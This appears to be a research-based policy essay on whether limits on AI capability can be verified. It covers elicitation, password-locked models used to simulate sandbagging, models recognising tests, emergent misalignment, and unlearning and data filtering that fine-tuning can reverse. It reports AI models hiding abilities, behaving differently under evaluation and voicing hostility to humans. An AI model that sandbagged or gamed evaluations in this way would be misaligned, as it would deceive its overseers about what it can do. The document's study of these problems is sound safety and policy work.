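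Research suggests that sudden jumps in a model's ability can sometimes be predicted. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning small models on a task makes the jump appear at a smaller scale. In some cases they used this to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, that gives around ten months' notice. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring could register gradual improvement.

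Researchers can predict the jumps much better in simple puzzles. Michaud and colleagues used an extension of an older puzzle in which the tasks are independent. For the older version, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) predicts when a small network will learn each skill. The model works because networks learn common skills well before rare ones, so the skills hardly interact. That simplification no longer holds when one skill depends on others, as in the newer puzzle.

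### Training on one subject, effects on others

Training a language model on one subject may also make it better at another. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, pretrained models with and without computer code in the data. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on general knowledge. The gains are fairly small, but the code contained little of the knowledge being tested.

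Whether a skill carries over also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. The model improved on other subjects as well when trained with reinforcement learning, but often lost ability elsewhere when fine-tuned on worked solutions. A regulator who knew only that a model's extra training was purely mathematical could not tell whether the model had become broader or narrower.

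In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues report a stranger side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were hostile to people or otherwise misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

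Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning adds very few new parameters. The exact rates are less reliable. The same paper cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

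Researchers still disagree about why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat the model like a person, and looks for the cause in how the training data relate to what the model has already learned. It also cites work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different learning schedules could teach a model the narrow task just as well without the broad damage, and found no strong example. They also found that the changes fine-tuning made to the model's internal activity on training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the changes on unrelated questions.

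Emergent misalignment concerns how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so it is only indirect evidence about scope. But it is a reason not to assume that a general model is specialised just because its last stage of training covered a single subject. The overlap Zhang and colleagues found also fits somewhat better with shared internal machinery than with many separate skills.

### Which kind of narrowness could serve as a limit

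Architecture sets the firmest limit on what a system can do. AlphaZero's chess network can output only chess moves and an estimate of the result. An inspector can see this from its design, and no prompt can change it. A developer could replace the input and output layers, but would then have to train the network for its new task. Architecture doesn't keep a system narrow if the system reads and writes ordinary language or code, because people can express almost any task in those.

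Narrow training data can also work, even when the architecture is general. Google DeepMind based the language model in AlphaGeometry 2 on Gemini, but trained it from scratch on artificial geometry problems. Before the 2024 contest, the full system could solve 83% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. To check such a limit, inspectors would need the training records, and the limit would last only until someone trained the model on something else. (Developers of genome models have tried a finer version of this, leaving out the DNA of viruses that infect people and other animals.)

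Instructions are the weakest basis for a limit. Telling a general model to discuss only holiday bookings removes none of its other abilities, and neither does adding contest software like that of Samadi and colleagues. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but doesn't guarantee that its other abilities are gone. Under a scheme like Aguirre's, which places fewer demands on narrow systems, regulators should count a specialised version of a general model as general unless its developer can show that it is narrow.

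It remains unclear how much ability a language model loses when it is trained only on one demanding field and the skills that field requires. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture on two collections of text, one general and one limited to mathematics, logic and enough plain language to follow a question. They could train a model on each collection at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and compare the models on school mathematics. At $3 an hour for an H100, and with the chip speeds that the draft treaty assumes, all six runs would cost less than $20,000. If the general model's advantage grew with scale, a limit on scope would sacrifice more ability each year as training runs grew.

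The researchers could also prune the general model for mathematics, using the penalty that worked on the puzzles. They could then ask all three models about computer security, fine-tune each on a small amount of security material, and measure how fast each one learns. If the pruned model learned no faster than the model trained only on mathematics, pruning would have made it narrow as well as small.

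## Whether tests can show what a model cannot do

To find out whether a mathematics model can also break into computer networks, an inspector has to let it try. A single success shows that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the inspector gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. A rule that requires extra safeguards once a model passes a test of a dangerous ability can rely on successes alone, but a ceiling requires someone to show that a model can't do the forbidden thing before anyone may use it.

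*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well when asked in the usual way. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce good answers, even if nobody has found that prompt. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. An evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to answer as a professional translator, but may not paste in a French dictionary. Showing that a model does not possess a capability is hard, because the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried. The definition also excludes capabilities that a user could easily add by fine-tuning, which a ceiling would have to cover.

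Luck adds to the problem. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that it fails n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. To be 95% sure that a model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts, an inspector would need to see it fail about 300 times in a row. A 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

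### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. Evaluators usually start by changing the prompt, for instance to ask the model to reason step by step. They can add solved examples, then give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a scaffold that lets it plan and check its work. They can also let it try many times and pick the best attempt. Fine-tuning goes furthest, because it changes the model's weights to suit the task.

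Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put all these techniques on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute that went into training the model, and C′ is the compute it would take to train a model that does as well without the technique. One of their examples comes from school mathematics problems. Researchers fine-tuned a copy of a language model to judge solutions, had the original write 100 solutions to each problem, and submitted the one that the judge rated highest. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that didn't have it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. Training the judge was cheap:

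7,500 problems × 100 solutions × 200 tokens = 150 million tokens

That is 0.05% of the 300 billion tokens used to train the original model. The table gives an example of each step, with figures from Davidson and colleagues:

| Step | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
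| Examples | A few solved problems in the prompt | Over 26 on one test, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffold | An agent that plans and revises its code | Over 10 on one test | None | 80 times |
| Repeated attempts | 100 solutions and a judge | Over 26 on one test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

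Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These numbers are rough, partly because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from papers by researchers who had reason to choose flattering tests. Many of the gains are narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. The measure is also unreliable where extra training compute barely improves the score. For one hard mathematics test, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they warn that some of these estimates look implausibly high. The figures are dated, because developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, which probably leaves less for others to add. The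 paper's advice is less dated. Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of the model.

### How much margin a limit needs

If later improvements can be worth ten times the training compute, a compute limit has to sit ten times below the point of danger. Suppose that an unimproved model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP, the level of Aguirre's cap:

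10²⁷ ÷ 10 = 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI used about five times that much to train Grok 4, so a cap with this margin would have forbidden a model that people already use.

For a limit on test scores, the margin depends on how fast the score rises with compute. Davidson and colleagues describe a mathematics test on which a model scored 52%, and one with about 200 times as much training compute scored 72%. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

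(72 − 52) ÷ log₁₀ 200 ≈ 8.7 points

If the danger began at 72%, the limit would have to be about 63% to leave a margin for tenfold improvements, 66% for fivefold ones and 61% for twentyfold ones. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the tenfold margin, though only nine percentage points, gives up about 17 months of growth.

Companies have added safety margins by lowering the score that counts as a pass. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and considered a threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also recommends margins in company thresholds, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly.

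Nobody knows whether a tenfold margin is enough. People can combine techniques, and Davidson and colleagues found too little data to say how large the combined gain would be, though they doubt that two tenfold gains would produce a hundredfold one.

### Planting an ability and looking for it

Few natural cases are known in which evaluators' best efforts missed an ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They trained open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters to answer as well as they could if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, in most cases the much smaller Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried different methods of recovering the full ability without the password. Entering the password showed them how well the model could really do, so they knew exactly how much each method had missed.

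The main experiments used four tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

| What the evaluators had | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|
| Good sample answers to tasks that need long responses | Most of the hidden ability, often from a single sample |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred samples |
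| Sample answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Only part of it, however many samples they used |
| A way to mark answers right or wrong, but no good samples | Most of it for programs and bugs, much less for mathematics |

For the tasks with long responses, 512 samples worked little better than four. Explaining bugs was a partial exception, because even good samples left the model well short of what it could do with the password. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Training on a subject they hadn't locked was not very effective, so an evaluator needs some idea of which subjects might be locked.

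The last row of the table describes reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. The method depends on the model getting some answers right at the start. A model imitating Pythia-1B solves hardly any math problems, so there is almost nothing to reinforce.

Elicitation worked best when somebody could supply good answers, which is a problem for a ceiling on superhuman ability because nobody can write sample answers for a task that no person can do. Evaluators have already faced a mild version of this problem. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which resembles the Llama experiment, where weak samples recovered only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning is more promising in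 fields such as programming and formal mathematics, where software can check an answer that no human could have produced.

The planted abilities may also be easier to find than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this in part by training tiny networks on a puzzle with the lock in place from the start, instead of adding it afterwards. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many samples, but it still worked. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the more basic objection that if a hidden ability is trivial to recover, success shows only that the hiding was weak. Researchers now build tougher cases, such as the models described in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), whose internal activity changes along with their answers when the password is missing. Training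 a model to hide an ability must leave that ability intact, or evaluators will be searching for something that is no longer there.

### How long the test runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a result depends on the amount of computation that evaluators allow. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. They compared each model's results at the usual budget with those at the larger one:

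| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
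| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Telling a model whether each answer was right also helped on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Attackers often get such feedback from the attempt itself, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

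The effect is clearest in hacking. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the difference by time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a law banned models with a horizon above eight hours, whether the same model was legal would depend on which of these budgets the test used.

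AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. To show that a model can't carry out a month-long project, testers therefore have to pay for very long failed attempts, and for enough of them to rule out bad luck.

The tests are becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, includes only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps the budget that small partly because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. Such a test could show that a model exceeds an eight-hour limit, but not that it is below a 40-hour one. AISI also warns that most of the task lengths are expert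 estimates rather than measured times, and that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

One of AISI's tests shows how quickly evidence that a model cannot do something can become outdated. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. By May, AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development), which completed the attack in three out of ten attempts.

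### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Even when a model can clearly do something, experts may disagree about how large an advance it is. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Critics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had helped publicise the model, wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

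Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Part of the disagreement arose because some critics had used results from the earlier of the two checkpoints, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in results. Harder tests later showed a clearer difference, but the highest achievable score on those tests can be uncertain. One consists of 898 known flaws, and its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them let an attacker run code of their choice, so Epoch AI had to choose a figure to count as full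 marks and used 65%.

The evidence on finding new flaws was harder to interpret. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and that much extra searching might have found many of the flaws even with older models. In curl, software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

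Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview took two months and had an interval ten months wide, even though the model was famous and the tests were widely used. If a rule had banned any model more than six months ahead of the trend, that estimate could not have shown whether Mythos Preview broke it.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently in it than in real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time.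 In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

The scores depend on details of the method. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of ordinary conversations came from which AI had written the replies, and could only partly correct for this. They also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which is different from whether they think about it unasked.

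Developers often check whether a model has noticed that it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model that makes no such remark may still have noticed. More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many dangerous tasks are ones that nobody currently gives a model in ordinary use.

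A model that recognises a test can score higher or lower as a result. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a model that recognises a benchmark may look up the answers, which makes it seem more able than it is. The paper also cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. Those experiments concern behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about ability tests, in which evaluators ask for the model's best effort. But they do mean that anyone setting a ceiling can't assume the model is making that effort.

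### When failure is good evidence

Engineers in other fields certify limits without proving them beyond all doubt, and some AI researchers think evaluators can do the same. Stelling and colleagues list "inability arguments" among the usual ways of making a safety case. These arguments hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what such an argument needs. It comes from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt and Roger did the password experiments.

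Evaluators test a model with a team at least as capable as the people who might misuse it. If 100 full-time specialists using every published technique can't get the model to help with an attack, a terrorist working alone with fewer skills and the same techniques probably can't either. The result is much weaker evidence about what a government with a large secret programme could do.

A second substitution deals with a model that might do worse in the test than in real use. Evaluators fine-tune it on tasks like the ones in the test and treat the improved version as the worst case. This works only if whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back in training, so that training can remove it. With only a few tasks, that may not happen. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and train on five, the model may still underperform on one of the other five for a reason that never came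 up in training.

The people who grade a model's attempts during training must also be able to tell good ones from poor ones. Training a model to copy human experts may not bring out its full ability, because it might perform better using its own methods. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

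Evaluators can check the whole procedure by planting hidden abilities in similar models and trying to recover them. If they can recover several kinds, their failure to find a dangerous ability is stronger evidence that the model being tested lacks it. However, they can plant only abilities they already know how to bring out.

Whether a low score shows a real limit also depends on how much computation the test allows. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a low score there is fairly good evidence of a real limit, at least with that scaffold. Their results on the 71 hacking tasks would not support such a conclusion, because every model was still improving with more tokens. Evaluators should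 also test the parts of a task separately. AISI's April test of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower would have shown more about the model's skill in the industrial part if the model had started there.

Under these conditions, an evaluator could reasonably certify that a model can't carry out a specific kind of attack within a stated budget, as of a certain date. This would be easiest for a model that fails even the simpler parts of the attack after fine-tuning, which is another reason to set the limit well below the point of danger. Certifying that a model is not superintelligent would require tests in nearly every field, including tests of skills that no human grader could recognise. For today's leading models, the tests described here fall far short of that.

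Any certificate also has to expire, because people keep finding better ways to scaffold and fine-tune models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests every few months and withdraw the model if it fails. A company that has published the weights can't withdraw them, so its evaluators would have to anticipate anything others might later do with the model, including fine-tuning it to restore knowledge the developer tried to remove.

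## Whether removed abilities can be restored in open-weight models

Restoring an ability that a developer has removed usually takes far less work than creating it did. How much less depends mainly on when the developer removed it. Knowledge that a developer trains out of a finished model tends to come back quickly, while knowledge left out of the training data is harder to add. Nearly all of the experiments use small models, though, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with each other.

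Developers train most open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests. This is weaker than removing the underlying ability, which stays in the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of further training can undo the refusal training.

### Forgetting after training

"Unlearning" methods are meant to delete knowledge from a trained model. One method trains the model to predict text on the unwanted subject badly while still predicting other text well. Another, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when the model processes text on the subject. Afterwards, the model often does little better than chance on questions about the subject.

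Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked it about the rest. Retraining on some of the dates could not teach the model the others, so any that it recovered must still have been in the weights.

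recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method they tried. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose the original model scores 70%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 61.6%, and the share of real knowledge that survived is:

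(61.6 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25) ≈ 81%

Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

Two of the three methods did much better on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand, with recovery rates below 35%. A developer who tests unlearning on freshly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it works. A capability ceiling would mostly concern skills, but Deeb and Roger say their test can't cover skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill teaches the others.

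### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already unlearned a subject. The training software makes a temporary copy, attacks it with fine-tuning as a misuser might, and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this with other attacks. In outline, training reduces:

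a × success of the simulated attack + b × damage to ordinary abilities

The weights a and b set how much general ability the developer will give up for protection. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished model with 26 attacks. The table gives their results for a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score before attack | Average score after attack | General knowledge before attack |
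|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR looks far better than RMU, though it lowers general knowledge scores by more than 12 percentage points. But an attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so the average score after attack is the wrong figure to rely on. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing little except the randomness. The best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

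Further tests also revealed side effects that the first tests had missed. A later version of the TAR model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%. On one test of harmful requests unrelated to the removed knowledge, it complied 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the original model.

Attackers can continue past the point where a test of a defence stopped. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) ran the same attack for longer on six defences that had worked at first. According to its subtitle, such defences "erode under continued training".

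### Copying the model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that a model's outputs are a poor guide to what it could relearn. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, because some of its Korean had survived in the weights.

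A new network with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This suggests that developers could make unlearning last by suppressing an ability in a finished model and then distilling that model into a fresh network. Distillation is usually a problem for a ceiling because it passes on abilities with little compute, but here it leaves out the suppressed ability because the new network copies only what its teacher displays.

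Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is zero, the model is unchanged. As α rises towards one, less of the old network remains, and the removal is harder to reverse but the repair takes more compute. β sets the strength of the noise. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining required. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

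These results come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma 2 2B, a real open-weight model, the method lowered general knowledge by nearly 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between protection and damage. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired this model with too little text, 0.015% of the amount Google used to train it.

At 60% to 80% of the original training compute, treating Llama 3.1 405B this way would take 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, so a developer would need an exemption to use the method on a large existing model. The method also doesn't affect copies of the old version that people have already downloaded.

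### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the need to remove an ability by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some of them without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first searched each document for terms on a list. The strictest version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which was between 8% and 9% of all documents. A milder version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This review added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

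Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard test of such knowledge, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly disabled one of the added defences. A company adapting an open model for its own customers could therefore remove such a defence by accident.

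Compared with the original training, the attack was tiny:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

The model is the same size in both cases, so this is also the attack's share of the original compute. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run such an attack could easily run it for longer. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the harmless stand-in data and tests that researchers use cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, a limit on compute would restrict something that costs an attacker less than good data does.

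A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject, prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. That is reasonable for a small model that mostly repeats what it has read, but less reassuring for one that can combine many passages into a plan. Drexler's idea of a strong learner with little knowledge faced the same difficulty.

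Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed offensive text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents but can learn to be offensive from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pattern, in which filtering limits broad fields of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

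Many of the abilities a ceiling would target are skills rather than collections of facts. A developer could delete training documents about a particular virus, but it is hard to say which documents to delete to keep a model from planning well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as an unsolved case, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

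### Whether filtering lasts in larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it without making the models worse at biology. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, since models can learn from short fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

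Filtering the training data worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

These figures describe the models as released and don't show how hard the knowledge is to restore. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, both filtering and RMU took less retraining to reverse, as a share of the original training. Filtering held up better than RMU, which took a thirteenth as much retraining to undo in the largest model. They also worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through a filter, in which case filtering could become less effective with scale instead of more.

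Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second measure. Every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, they used some of the discarded medical documents to push the model towards predicting such text badly. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The percentages compare this with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter used in pretraining:

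| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens (0.006%) | 390,000 tokens (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens (0.003%) | 470,000 tokens (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens (0.001%) | 1.58 million tokens (0.015%) |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens (0.0005%) | 2.09 million tokens (0.010%) |

At the largest model size, restoring the knowledge took 20 times as much compute after suppression, which did little damage to general ability. Even so, restoring it would take a single H100 about 13 seconds at the chip speed that the draft treaty assumes.

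O'Brien's filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of retraining, about 3,000 times as many as it took to undo filtering alone in Glarou and Jaggi's study. Part of the difference is probably due to how the researchers measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, which would not help it answer O'Brien's factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi found some support for this in their two largest model sizes, where the suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the filtered ones even after much longer retraining. A regulator who relied on text prediction alone might conclude that a removal had failed when much of the useful knowledge was still missing.

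All of these models are far from the frontier. Each of O'Brien's models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, by the usual rule of thumb, which is about 1/1,600 of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

### A genome model without certain viruses

Evo 2 is a more realistic test because scientists use it. It is also much larger than the models in the experiments above, with 40 billion parameters. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's training data, and the released model predicted those sequences poorly.

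Researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 and recovered part of the missing ability, including on viruses they had left out of the fine-tuning. Leaving viral data out of the original training was therefore not a permanent limit, probably because much of what a model learns from other DNA also applies to viruses. On at least one practical prediction task, however, the restored model did only slightly better than guessing, and these studies don't show that anyone could use it to design a working virus.

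### OpenAI's worst-case test

Instead of removing an ability, a developer can check before release that even a determined attacker could not push the model past a limit. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning and gave the model tools, then compared the result with other open and closed models.

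The altered model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the weights after its safety advisory group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to High in either field (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

OpenAI's test of the altered model is better evidence than a test of the unaltered one, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself. The test also shows only what OpenAI could do with mid-2025 methods. Within months, Samadi and colleagues built their gold-medal programming system around the same model.

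OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether one more release would add to the danger, but it would be a poor rule for setting a ceiling, since each release would raise the level that the next could reach.

### How small the changes are

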